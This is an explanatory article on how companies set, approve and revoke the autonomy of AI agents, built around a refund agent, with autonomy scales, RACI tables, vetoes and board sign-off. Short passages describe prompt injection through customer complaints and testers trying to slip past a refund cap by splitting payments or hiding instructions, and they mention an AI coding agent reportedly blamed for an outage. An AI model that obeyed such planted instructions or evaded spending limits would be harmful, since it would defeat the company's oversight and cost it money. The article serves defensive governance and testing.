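# Who decides how much autonomy a company's AI systems have, and who can shut them down

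## What is decided when a company gives an AI system more autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying a refund or changing a database, as well as producing text. A company that uses one has to decide how much the agent may do before a person steps in, who may widen that freedom, who may narrow it, and who may stop the agent in an emergency. Companies already make similar decisions about their staff. For example, a new clerk may approve small expenses but must take larger ones to a manager. Software can act faster and more often than a clerk, so a bad rule can cause harm many times before anyone checks.

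Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, includes only those that can pursue a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, choose their own tools and change something outside the conversation. The last condition makes authority a pressing matter, because an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its text.

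### A refund agent at six levels

An AI system's autonomy level is its position on a scale of how much it may do without human approval. For example, a customer-service agent can read a complaint, look up the order and, if it has access to the payment system, send the customer a refund. Its autonomy level depends on how much of this it may do alone.

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes a six-step scale modeled on the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that issues security guidance and published the proposal. He offered it as a sketch for discussion. The steps for refunds are as follows.

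- Level 0, no autonomy: the agent recommends a refund. An employee decides and makes the payment.
- Level 1, assisted: the agent prepares the payment and waits. An employee approves, changes or rejects each one before any money moves.
- Level 2, supervised: an employee approves a plan or a batch, say all the morning's complaints about one faulty kettle, and the agent works through it alone. The employee can pause or cancel the run.
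- Level 3, conditional: managers set limits beforehand, such as a maximum sum. The agent decides and pays within them and passes everything else to a person.
- Level 4, high autonomy: the agent handles refunds across the board. Staff watch for anomalies, such as a run of payments to one account, and intervene when something looks wrong.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the agent sets its own goals and may change its own behaviour, under strategic oversight only. Reavis considers this unfit for companies today.

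The largest step is from Level 2 to Level 3. Up to Level 2, somebody sees at least an outline of what the agent is about to do, but from Level 3 on, people see only the rule beforehand. Software must therefore be able to check the limits and block a forbidden payment before it goes out. Reavis suspects that many organisations are heading for Level 3 without realising it. He would have more senior people sign for each higher level.

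A single autonomy level may be too coarse for a whole agent. The refund agent could sit at Level 3 for small refunds and at Level 1 for closing a customer's account, though Reavis leaves open whether a scale should allow this. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a design for agents that gradually earn autonomy, assigns it skill by skill. Autonomy already varies by task in existing products. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent uses the same window to passively answer questions and to act largely independently on websites, so a user may not foresee which requests will have real consequences.

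The level also doesn't account for what is at stake. Reavis points out that Level 3 autonomy over easily reversed actions carries a different risk from Level 3 over money. He also asks whether any AI system should have Level 4 autonomy for financial transactions, a question that applies to the refund agent.

### Why the numbers do not carry over between scales

The oil company ExxonMobil uses its own five-step scale. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes it with a phrase for the human's part at each step. At A1 ("hands on"), the agent does one bounded task each time a person calls it. At A2 ("instructions on"), it gives advice and people carry it out. At A3 ("eyes on"), the agent acts, but a person must approve the action, or the company must be able to reverse it or limit the damage. At A4 ("mind on"), people set the goal and constraints but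 don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. At A5 ("mind off"), people set policy, and the agent makes operational decisions within it.

Agents fail in different ways as they gain autonomy. An A2 agent fails by giving bad advice and an A3 agent by doing something unwanted. Failures at A4 usually come from a badly specified goal, and those at A5 from a gap in governance. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. Much depends on which actions count as reversible. They give code committed to a repository as a reversible example, since a developer can roll it back, and commands to a chemical plant as an irreversible one. A refund falls somewhere between, because the company can ask for the money back but the customer may have spent it.

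*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the first, the user is an operator who is in charge of the work and calls on the agent for help. At the second, the user is a collaborator who shares planning and execution with the agent. At the third, the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences and direction. At the fourth, the user is an approver, whom the agent asks only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action. At the fifth, the user is an observer who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Consultants and approvers differ less than their names suggest. The agent might ask a consultant, "What would put this right for the customer?" and an approver, "Shall I refund the full price?"

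The word "approver" invites a mistake. In this scheme it marks high autonomy, because the agent seldom asks. An employee who approves every single refund is working with a low-autonomy agent. Four arrangements at the refund desk come out roughly like this:

| Arrangement | CSA | ExxonMobil | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommends, employee pays | 0 | A2 | Operator (L1) |
| Agent pays after an employee approves each refund | 1 | A3 | Operator (L1) |
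| Agent pays up to a limit and asks about the rest | 3 | A3 or A4 | Approver (L4) |
| Agent pays alone, staff watch the logs | 4 | A4 or A5 | Observer (L5) |

The third arrangement is A3 if a supervisor follows the work and can undo or offset a wrong payment, and A4 if people only set the limits in advance.

Other scales add to the confusion by using the same labels for different levels of autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses levels A0 to A4 and states that they are not meant to be universal. Its A3 agent carries out consequential actions by itself within set bounds, while ExxonMobil's A3 agent works under supervision. In *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026), L3 covers low-risk or reversible actions within a policy and a budget, while Feng and colleagues use L3 for an agent that consults its user. If a company authorises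 "level 3" without naming the scale, it has not specified what the system may do.

### Capability sets a ceiling on permission

These scales all describe what an agent does alone, without separating what it is able to do from what it is allowed to do. ExxonMobil assesses the two separately. Its reviewers first grade what a system can technically do, from C1 to C5. A C1 system returns a result when called, as a pattern-recognition model does. A C2 system reasons well enough to advise. A C3 system plans and uses tools to finish a task that a person has defined, while a C4 system takes a goal and works out the steps. A C5 system could run an entire operation, monitoring itself and adapting.

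Each grade caps the system's allowed autonomy, which is what the company authorises it to do alone. A C3 system can receive at most A3, and a C4 system at most A4. Within that cap, the reviewers weigh the possible impact, whether the company can reverse the agent's actions and who would answer for a failure, then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company redesigns the application before deploying it.

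The argument for treating capability only as a ceiling on autonomy comes from ordinary employment. Someone may be able to do a task and still need a manager's approval, because the approval depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who would bear it. Similarly, a better model does not make a refund paid in error easier to recover. Zheng and colleagues report that ExxonMobil runs both of the systems they describe one level below the ceiling, though they add that a system may run at its ceiling where the company understands and manages the risks. Separating autonomy from capability also lets the company move a system from A2 to A3, or back, without reassessing its capability.

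For a company, however, the cap is best read as a cautious default. Zheng and colleagues allow that a less capable system may receive greater freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with the table that limits every C1 system to A1. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs all day in the background with nobody watching. They call it highly autonomous, and it is probably harmless. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so developers can give a capable system little autonomy or a limited system a lot. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, describes an older scheme by Morris and colleagues that ties the two together, with autonomy increasing as AI becomes more general.

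Usage data give the separation some support. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, its coding agent, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were trusting the agent more for reasons besides its raw ability. Anthropic concedes that the measure is rough, since a faster model finishes the same work in less time.

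Reavis calls a policy meaningless if it confines an AI system to development machines while the system still has access to live ones. Similarly, if a policy caps refunds at a modest sum but the agent's login to the payment system has no cap, the agent can refund as much as the login permits.

### Promotion, demotion and the person who answers

A promotion is an authorised move of an AI system to a higher autonomy level. A demotion is a move to a lower one, by decision or by automatic trigger. A kill switch is any mechanism that stops the system at once by ending its processes or cutting off its access, such as revoking the refund agent's login to the payment system. *The Digital Apprentice* deliberately treats promotion and demotion differently. The agent cannot promote itself, and a promotion needs both evidence of competence at the skill and a recorded human authorisation. When quality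 drops, the system demotes the skill automatically. This is sensible for refunds because delaying a demotion loses money, whereas delaying a promotion only takes some staff time.

Organisations often record who makes such moves in a RACI table, a management tool from the 1950s. Each row is an activity, each column is a role, and the letters in the cells show each role's part in the activity. New Mexico State University's *RACI Matrix Quick Guide* (2026) gives the usual meanings. Responsible people do the work, Accountable people answer for the result, Consulted people give their views beforehand, and Informed people receive updates but have no power to approve.

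The strictest rule limits each task to one Accountable person or role. The University of Oxford (2020) and the University of California, San Francisco's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* both set this limit, though the New Mexico guide softens it to "usually". Several people may share the Responsible role. The limit on Accountable is meant to stop people from assuming that a colleague is looking after the matter. In a row for "set the refund limit", an analyst might be Responsible for drafting the figure and the head of customer service Accountable for it, with the fraud team Consulted beforehand and call-centre staff Informed.

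In the next row, "pay refunds within the limit", the agent does the work. McDaniel (2026), an adviser at the consultancy Gartner, accepts that an AI system can fill the R but insists that the A remain human, "for now". He argues that an AI system cannot explain a breach of the rules to a board, and that after a costly error the company can discipline only the person who signed off the output. His example is a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, which the *Financial Times* attributed to an AI coding agent. Amazon disputed the report and blamed the people who had let the code into production. McDaniel's view is a consultant's opinion, but it follows from the purpose of the A. In Oxford's guide, those who are Responsible answer directly to the person who is Accountable, and an agent has no job or reputation to lose.

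This fits ExxonMobil's rule that no agent should work at a level above the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept. At A5, Zheng and colleagues place accountability with the organisation that delegates the authority. A RACI table also requires the organisation to name an accountable role within it, which is harder with bought-in agents. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a vendor's platform as a joint product in which the vendor cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. The Accountable person at the refund desk therefore answers for a system the company only partly controls.

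### How autonomy rises without a decision

The increases in autonomy described so far are promotions that a named person approves. In practice, much of the increase probably happens in other ways. Reavis estimates, from conversations and industry surveys, that most organisations using agents have no formal levels and decide case by case, without technical enforcement. This estimate is impressionistic, but there is better evidence for some of the ways autonomy gradually increases.

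Adding a tool is the clearest example of how a company can expand what an agent can do without changing its autonomy level. If an engineer connects the refund agent to the system that issues store credit, the agent can give away value in a second form, perhaps one that the refund limit does not cover. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the agent has gained agency, meaning the capacity to carry out actions, but its autonomy has not changed. They still hold that a new tool or environment can invalidate an earlier finding about autonomy, because it changes the situations in which the agent should ask.

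A model update can have a similar effect without any visible change. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* lists prompts, models, tools and memories among the changing parts that a company should put through release management, the formal control of new software versions. A company can do this only if it knows about the change, but Staufer and colleagues found that the model is chosen automatically on HubSpot's agent platform.

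The third way a system can gain autonomy is by delegating to other agents. ExxonMobil's reviewers graded each component of one system at C3 but the whole at C4, because together the components could diagnose and repair a fault. A refund agent that can hand work to a fraud-checking agent and a payments agent should also be graded as part of the whole system. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* reserves its highest level for agents that may delegate authority to others. In the role-based scale, the "user" may itself be an AI agent, so having an "approver" does not guarantee that a human approved anything.

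People can also become less careful about approving an agent's requests while the procedure stays the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, although they reject 39% of its plans. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness because most requests are harmless, but a trial with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. These are a vendor's figures, published in support of a feature that replaces the requests, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Refund clerks may do better or worse. But if a clerk approves everything, a Level 1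 agent can in effect pay any refund it proposes, without even the limits that Level 3 would impose.

Users also raise the level deliberately. In Anthropic's earlier study, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%, so many had switched from approving actions to monitoring them. That may be a reasonable way to supervise, but in CSA terms the user has still moved the agent from Level 1 towards Level 4. Employers have begun to get some control over this. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators stop its Copilot coding tools from skipping permission requests.

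A vendor can give many companies' AI systems more autonomy at once by changing a default setting. On 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans began using an automated classifier in place of human approval, unless a user or administrator had chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic extended the change to most of its other apps and promised to email enterprise administrators before changing their default. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the trial, so it may well be safer than approval by a tired reviewer. But a company that left the setting alone has given its agents more autonomy without anyone there approving the change.

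Staufer and colleagues found that people building agents on business platforms keep close control while configuring them, at the first or second user-role level, but that the finished agents often run at the third to fifth level, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. A review based on the design session would miss most of the autonomy, even if it described that session correctly.

To address a related problem, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, for one set of technical specifications and one environment. A change to either could void the certificate until the developer renewed it, with a faster route for minor updates. A company could apply the same rule internally and treat a new tool, a new model or a changed default as a possible increase in autonomy until someone with authority has reviewed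 it. This would require many reviews, since prompts and models change often, and the company would still have to define which changes are minor.

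## Who should approve a promotion, and when must the board sign?

If every request to give an agent more freedom goes to the top of the company, senior people will spend their time on trivial agents or sign without reading. But if the team that uses the agent decides, the people who save money by removing a human check also judge whether the company still needs it. Some published schemes therefore require more senior approval as an agent gains freedom or reach, but they differ on who has the final say and what the board of directors should do.

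### The approval ladder

In Reavis's proposal for the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), the business owner, who is in charge of the work the agent does, approves Levels 0 and 1. For an agent that handles refunds, that might be the head of customer service. Level 2 requires approval from a manager and the security team, and Level 3 from a review board. Level 4 requires approval from the chief technology officer (CTO) or the chief information security officer (CISO), together with the board of directors. Nobody can approve Level 5. A team that wants a higher level submits a request with supporting evidence. Approved agents then come up for review at intervals from a year to a week, with the shortest for the most autonomous.

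It makes sense to involve the committee at Level 3, because from that level on, employees don't see refunds before they are issued and so can't catch bad approvals early.

Responsibility is less clear when two parties approve a promotion together. If a manager and the security team both sign for Level 2 and the agent then pays the same complaint forty times, each can say that the other was meant to check for duplicates. The ladder also assigns approvers by autonomy level alone. An agent that hands out $10 vouchers and one that pays suppliers would go to the same review board at Level 3, although Reavis himself notes that the level doesn't account for what is at stake. And boards don't meet often enough to carry out weekly reviews at Level 4, so someone else must keep checking the agent, and the company should name that person when the board signs.

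Many organisations have no rule for such decisions. Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026), a guide for security teams that use AI agents, cites a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 41% of organisations reported using generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy. Another 39% described their use as informal, with no policy. These figures don't show who owns the agents or how often boards are involved, but an organisation without a policy probably has no agreed approver either. Security teams manage permissions as part of their job, so other departments may well be less organised.

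### A RACI table that fails its own test

A RACI table ought to settle who answers for what. *Operating Model* (2026) contains a detailed one. It belongs to FSI-AgentGov, a published framework for financial firms that run agents on Microsoft's software. The framework sorts agents into three zones by how widely people use them, and lists 28 activities across the zones, each with its own row. The usual rule is that every row should have exactly one Accountable role. Half of the rows follow it:

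| Zone | One Accountable role | None | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: personal agents | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2: team agents | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3: enterprise agents | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Most of the failures are in Zone 3, where an agent can do the most damage. The governance committee row lists five roles as Accountable: compliance, the CISO, legal, the chief risk officer and the board. Annual validation has three, including the external auditor, who would share accountability for work that an auditor should judge from outside. No one is Accountable or Responsible for training the operators.

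*Operating Model* defines Accountable as having final approval authority, whereas most guides define it as answering for the result. This partly justifies putting several As in a row, since they could mean that several people must each approve, and the summary of Zone 3 mentions multiple approvals. Even then, the table can't show who decides if four people agree and the fifth objects, or who answers for the result if all five approve and the agent goes wrong.

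The change control row matters most for promotions because FSI-AgentGov has no row for raising an agent's autonomy level. A higher refund limit for an agent already in use would presumably count as a change. For changes, the CISO is Responsible and nobody is Accountable. Elsewhere in the document, the governance committee approves changes of model, which are one way autonomy can rise unnoticed.

The document also contradicts itself on the board's role. Its table makes the board both Responsible and Accountable for deploying an enterprise agent to production, which by the document's own definitions means that the directors deploy it themselves. The platform administrators, who would actually do this, have no column in the table. Further down, the document gives the governance committee final authority and sends only material issues to the chief executive or the board. The committee should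 give its final approval ten days after a request, though it normally meets monthly. If the board also had to approve each deployment, an agent could wait for months.

These faults remain in *RACI Matrix* (2025), the December 2025 beta, which has the same 28 rows with the same letters. They were still there in May 2026 and could cause trouble with regulators, because under *Operating Model*, firms are expected to rely on the assignments when they prepare papers for examiners.

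In all 12 rows for personal and team agents, the board is Informed. If a bank's staff set up 100 team agents in a quarter, with eight rows for each agent, the directors would receive 800 notices, some of them about who had trained the team. Nobody could use this information, and the notices might do harm. If one of them mentioned an agent that later lost money, the record would show that the board had known. The directors would be better served by a single page each quarter, which could give the number of agents at each autonomy level, the most that each could lose, the promotions since the last report, and any that went ahead over an objection.

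### A separate decision for each kind of action

Reavis left open whether one agent could hold different levels for different actions. Zeltser answers that it should. His matrix has a row for each workflow, and within the row the company sets autonomy separately for five kinds of action:

- Read: looking up data.
- Write: making a change that the AI can undo itself in the same system.
- Send: communicating with anyone outside the team.
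- Spend: committing money or other resources.
- Delete: destroying something that only a saved copy or a rebuild can bring back.

His levels run from L0 to L4, and not all of them match the CSA level with the same number. At his L2, a person approves every action, as at the CSA's Level 1. His L3 and L4 are close to the CSA's Levels 3 and 4.

The refund agent might have Read at L4, to look up orders freely, and Spend at L3, for refunds of up to $50. A promotion then changes a single entry, so the approver can decide whether the agent may issue refunds of up to $50 on its own without also deciding what it may do to customer records. This should make decisions easier and send fewer of them to senior people.

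Two of Zeltser's rules would limit the refund agent's autonomy. First, when a step combines several kinds of action, the lowest of their levels applies. If the agent pays a refund and emails the customer in one step, and Send is at L2, a person must approve the whole step. The second rule covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the AI in text it reads. The refund agent reads complaints from strangers, and one could include an instruction to pay. In such workflows, Zeltser advises keeping costly or irreversible actions at L2 or below unless the company tightens other limits, such as the amount the agent can spend. The refund agent could therefore reach L3 only with a strict spending cap.

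Zeltser concedes that few products can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce the limits on a system's autonomy, he would reduce that autonomy to a level the company can enforce. An approver therefore needs to know what the payment system can block before agreeing to fine-grained permissions.

Zeltser also gives every row an expiry date. Once it passes, any action above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews the row, so staff have to approve each action again. This gives the company a reason to hold the review on time. He suggests matching the expiry to an existing cycle, such as the company's annual policy review, and adjusting it mainly by how much damage a wrong action could do. FSI-AgentGov has quarterly reviews for team agents, and adds monthly monitoring and yearly validation for enterprise agents.

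The stakes are probably a better guide to how often to review an agent than its autonomy level alone. But frequent reviews can't replace a limit on payments, because an agent that pays 2,000 wrong refunds a day will pay 14,000 between weekly reviews.

### Should the person who gains from autonomy answer for it?

Zeltser makes one person responsible for the AI's actions and for deciding whether to renew, promote or demote it. In his examples, that person is someone who runs the work, such as the network security lead for an agent that cleans up firewall rules. At the refund desk, it would be the head of customer service, who stands to gain from Level 3 through shorter queues and lower staff costs.

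The head of customer service is well placed to be Accountable for the agent's refunds, because they know which complaints are usually genuine, hear about mistakes early and have the staff to correct them. If the compliance department were Accountable instead, customer service could treat the agent as somebody else's problem. It also helps if wrong refunds come out of the customer service budget.

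Approving the promotion is different because some of the harm falls on other people. The finance department may absorb the losses from fraud, and a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses has no say in the decision. Companies already handle this problem in ordinary payments through separation of duties, which means no one person controls every step of a sensitive transaction. For example, the employee who requests a payment can't also approve it.

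A company can apply the same principle by giving the refunds and the decision to promote the agent separate rows in the RACI table. The head of customer service is Accountable for the refunds at every level. At Level 1 the same person can safely be Accountable for the promotion decision too, since an employee still approves every payment. Somebody else becomes Accountable for that decision once the agent can pay without a person checking each refund.

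Under FSI-AgentGov, the business owner who requests an enterprise agent also sits on the governance committee that approves it, so requesting and approving are only partly separate. It would be safer for the owner to present the case, answer questions and leave before the vote. The framework lets small firms give one person several roles if they keep duties adequately separated for critical controls. In a very small company, this may only mean that a second person signs.

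A company can also lose track of who is accountable when it reorganises. Large firms often move the running of their AI programmes into business units. *Operating Model* warns financial firms that the named officers whom regulators hold accountable remain accountable after the work moves.

### Should the risk team have a veto?

Many companies organise control in three lines. The business units are the first line, the risk and compliance staff who check them are the second, and internal audit is the third. Risk and compliance staff usually see requests for promotion, but companies differ on whether they can stop one.

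The argument for letting reviewers advise but not block is that the business should be responsible for its own risks. People who can block a project but gain nothing from its success may block too much, and managers may stop thinking about risk if they expect somebody else to catch every problem. OpenAI takes this approach to model releases in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers models that could cause severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair.

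*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the framework, argues that four groups should each have a veto over a risky deployment. The author's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1986 its engineers could advise against the launch but couldn't stop it, and the people who decided were under political pressure. The author concedes that a company could easily ignore such a rule if it wasn't committed to it. *Challenger* illustrates the danger of having no veto, but one disaster isn't enough to tell how many sound projects a veto would delay.

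OpenAI has since adopted vetoes for a different decision. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes the process. The training team writes its argument that the run is safe. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. The leader in charge of the run remains directly responsible for the safety argument and for the response to any incident, and this counts in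 performance reviews.

This arrangement answers part of the case against a veto, since the project's owner remains accountable for it even though others can refuse approval. It is also new. When OpenAI published the guidelines in September 2026, it was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them. They cover training, so they don't give the Safety Advisory Group a veto over releases.

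A veto gives little protection if management can remove the people who hold it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports a dispute over whether OpenAI did something close to this. The *Financial Times* wrote that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. A company can weaken its second line by reorganising it, even if the RACI table stays the same, so the board should hear about such reorganisations.

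Anthropic has strengthened outside review. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covers catastrophic risks, staff could report breaches anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly, it said, to make its decision-making more transparent and accountable. According to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained new powers in April. It can request an external review of the company's risk reports, must approve the reviewers the company selects, and receives regular briefings.

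The trust is meant to be independent of the company's shareholders. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an older post, explains that the trust's rules should insulate the trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic and that the trustees were due to elect a majority of the board. One reader commented that they doubted the trust would be a meaningful check. The new powers give the trust more power over the evidence, but not a vote on releasing a model. OpenAI's framework, by comparison, names the person who makes that decision and gives the advisory group less independence from that person.

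For the refund agent, the second line should have a veto that the chief executive can override. A mistaken veto wastes only some staff time, because people go on approving refunds as before. To override a veto, the chief executive would sign a risk acceptance, a statement by someone with authority that the company will tolerate a known remaining risk. It should give the likely loss and the risk team's objection, and the board should receive a copy. The business then still makes the decision, but it can't override the objection without the board being told.

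### When the board must sign

The legal case for involving the board rests on the directors' duty of oversight. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, this duty is named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, to proceed after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety, which was central to the business.

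These cases support regular reports to the board more than board signatures. The court didn't suggest that Blue Bell's directors should have approved each product, and shareholders who sue have to show bad faith, which is difficult. The duty also depends on the business. An online retailer that lets an agent control most of its refunds has a stronger reason to bring the agent to the board's attention than a cement company with a few hundred customers does.

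A better reason to require the board's signature is that the possible loss exceeds what management can accept. Executives usually have limits on what they can spend or sign for, and an agent shouldn't become a way around those limits. Suppose the refund agent can issue 2,000 refunds a day of up to $100 each, and staff would take two days to notice a fault. In the worst case, the company loses $100 × 2,000 × 2, or $400,000. If management can accept a loss of only up to $250,000, the board must approve the promotion, even though each refund is small and the agent is only at Level 3.

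The company can avoid needing board approval by reducing the worst-case loss. Cutting the cap to $50 or noticing the fault in one day would each halve the loss to $200,000. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every refund is wrong and that the company recovers nothing, but it leaves out damage to customers' trust.

A board paper also helps because managers have to describe the worst case in writing to people who don't run the project. Directors are less likely than the head of customer service to have a target for staff costs, though they may want savings for other reasons.

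The case against routine board sign-off is strong. Directors have little time. In FSI-AgentGov's table, the board is Accountable in seven of the 16 rows for each enterprise agent, so the directors of a bank with 20 such agents would have 140 items to answer for, some of them every quarter. Few directors can judge test results, so most would depend on a summary by the people who want the approval. Board approval can also weaken accountability lower down. If the agent fails, the head of customer service can point out that the directors approved it, and the directors will find it hard to criticise their own decision.

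Directors can manage without much technical expertise if they ask how much the company could lose, who would answer for the loss and whether the risk team objected. The risk team can present its view separately, so the directors don't rely on one summary. Keeping a named executive Accountable after the board signs reduces the problem of diluted accountability but probably doesn't remove it. None of these measures gives directors more time, so the board should see only a few cases.

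OpenAI keeps its board further from individual decisions. The chief executive or a designate signs them, but a committee of directors can see how the process works, review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, management presents material changes in the rules to that committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

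OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't require the board's signature even for the most dangerous class of models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The approval rules may change in a new version of the framework, which OpenAI was preparing in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

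A power to reverse decisions works well for mistakes that the company can undo. It is less useful for refunds, because the money may be gone before the directors next meet. The board has to decide beforehand when the losses could be large and hard to recover.

Most companies would probably do best to have the board set limits once a year and approve exceptions. The board would decide the largest loss that management may accept from any one agent, and list the actions that no agent may take alone. It would then have to sign when an agent's worst plausible loss exceeds the limit, whatever its autonomy level, or when an agent would get Level 4 autonomy over money or anything else equally hard to recover. This departs from the CSA's ladder, under which the board must approve every Level 4 agent, including those that don't need a director's attention, such as one that sorts incoming post.

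### The promotion rows for the refund agent

The table below applies this to the refund agent, with one Accountable role in each row. RACI has no letter for a role that can refuse, so V marks a role with a veto. The engineers change the agent's permissions and the head of customer service prepares the request, so both can be Responsible. At Level 2, the head of customer service's manager, the operations director, makes the decision, and the security team's veto preserves the CSA's joint approval. At Level 3, the chair of the review board is Accountable, because a whole committee is hard to hold to account. At Level 4, the CTO is Accountable, which leaves the CISO free to object on behalf of the security team.

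The chief executive can override a veto by the security or risk team, but not one by the board. Raising the refund cap for an agent already at Level 3 requires the approvals in the Level 3 row again. If the worst plausible loss is above the board's limit, the request needs the approvals in the Level 4 row, even if the agent will stay at Level 3. A dash means the role takes no part, though the directors still see every promotion in their quarterly summary.

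| Promotion to | Engineers | Head of customer service | Operations director | Security team | Risk and compliance | Chair of review board | CTO | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: employee approves each refund | R | A | I | I | I | – | – | – |
| Level 2: employee approves a batch | R | R | A | V | C | I | – | – |
| Level 3: agent pays within a cap | R | R | C | V | V | A | I | – |
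| Level 4: agent pays, staff watch for anomalies | R | R | C | V | V | C | A | V |

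## What evidence should a promotion require?

Whoever signs off on a promotion is predicting how an agent will behave when people check less of its work, using evidence mostly gathered when they checked more. A request therefore has to show both that the agent has done well so far and that the company could limit the damage if it later did badly. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) argues that autonomy should grow with demonstrated reliability rather than assumed readiness. The paper sets no thresholds, and its example of an agent that answers customers' emails is hypothetical. Utah's regulators have had to set numerical thresholds for AI systems that prescribe medicine.

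### What the request should contain

For the refund agent, a request should have five parts:

- Task record: how many refunds the agent has handled, of what kinds and sizes, with which version of the model, and how many of them an employee changed or rejected.
- Errors: every known mistake, with its cause, its cost and who bore that cost.
- Reversibility: how much of the money from wrong payments the company has actually recovered, and how long that took.
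- Stop and rollback: when staff last stopped the agent and restored the records it had changed, and how long each step took.
- Monitors: who will watch the agent after the promotion, during which hours, and who covers for them.

The team should sort errors by severity, because a single error rate can hide the serious ones. Suppose employees corrected ten of the agent's last 500 proposals. If each would have overpaid a customer by $2, the total loss would have been $20, which the approver can reasonably ignore. If one of the ten would instead have sent a customer's address to another customer, the error rate is still 2%, but the promotion should wait until engineers have found the cause.

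A promotion should require evidence that staff have tested stopping the agent while it is working through a batch, since stopping halfway can leave some customers paid and others unpaid, with no clear record of which. The test also shows whether the people named as monitors have the logins they would need.

The CSA has checklists for Levels 2 to 4, the range in which people give up most of their checks. Each promotion removes a different check, so what the approver most needs to know also changes.

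At Level 2, an employee approves a plan and no longer sees each payment, so the request should show that the agent keeps to its plans. The simplest evidence is a comparison of approved batches with the payments that followed. If an employee approved 40 kettle refunds and the agent paid 43, the agent isn't ready for Level 2.

At Level 3, a limit in the software replaces the employee, so testers should try to get past it. If the cap is $50, they can ask for $51, ask for $90 in two parts, or hide an instruction to pay more in a complaint. The payment system should refuse each time, even if the agent tries to pay. The approver also needs a sample of cases that the agent decided alone, to check whether any should have gone to a person.

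At Level 4, staff see only what looks wrong, so the evidence has to cover the staff and their alarms as well as the agent. The security team could stage a run of fake payments to one account on a Saturday night and time the response. The estimate of the worst plausible loss, which determines whether the board must sign, depends on how long staff take to notice a fault. If the estimate in the request is based on two days and staff take four in the drill, it is half what it should be.

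Much of this evidence is easy to collect at Level 1, because an employee already decides on every proposal and the company only has to keep a record of the decisions. A company that starts an agent at Level 3 has no such record. It can create one by having the agent draft decisions for a few weeks while employees handle the same complaints as usual, then comparing the drafts with the employees' decisions.

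### Reversible actions can have irreversible consequences
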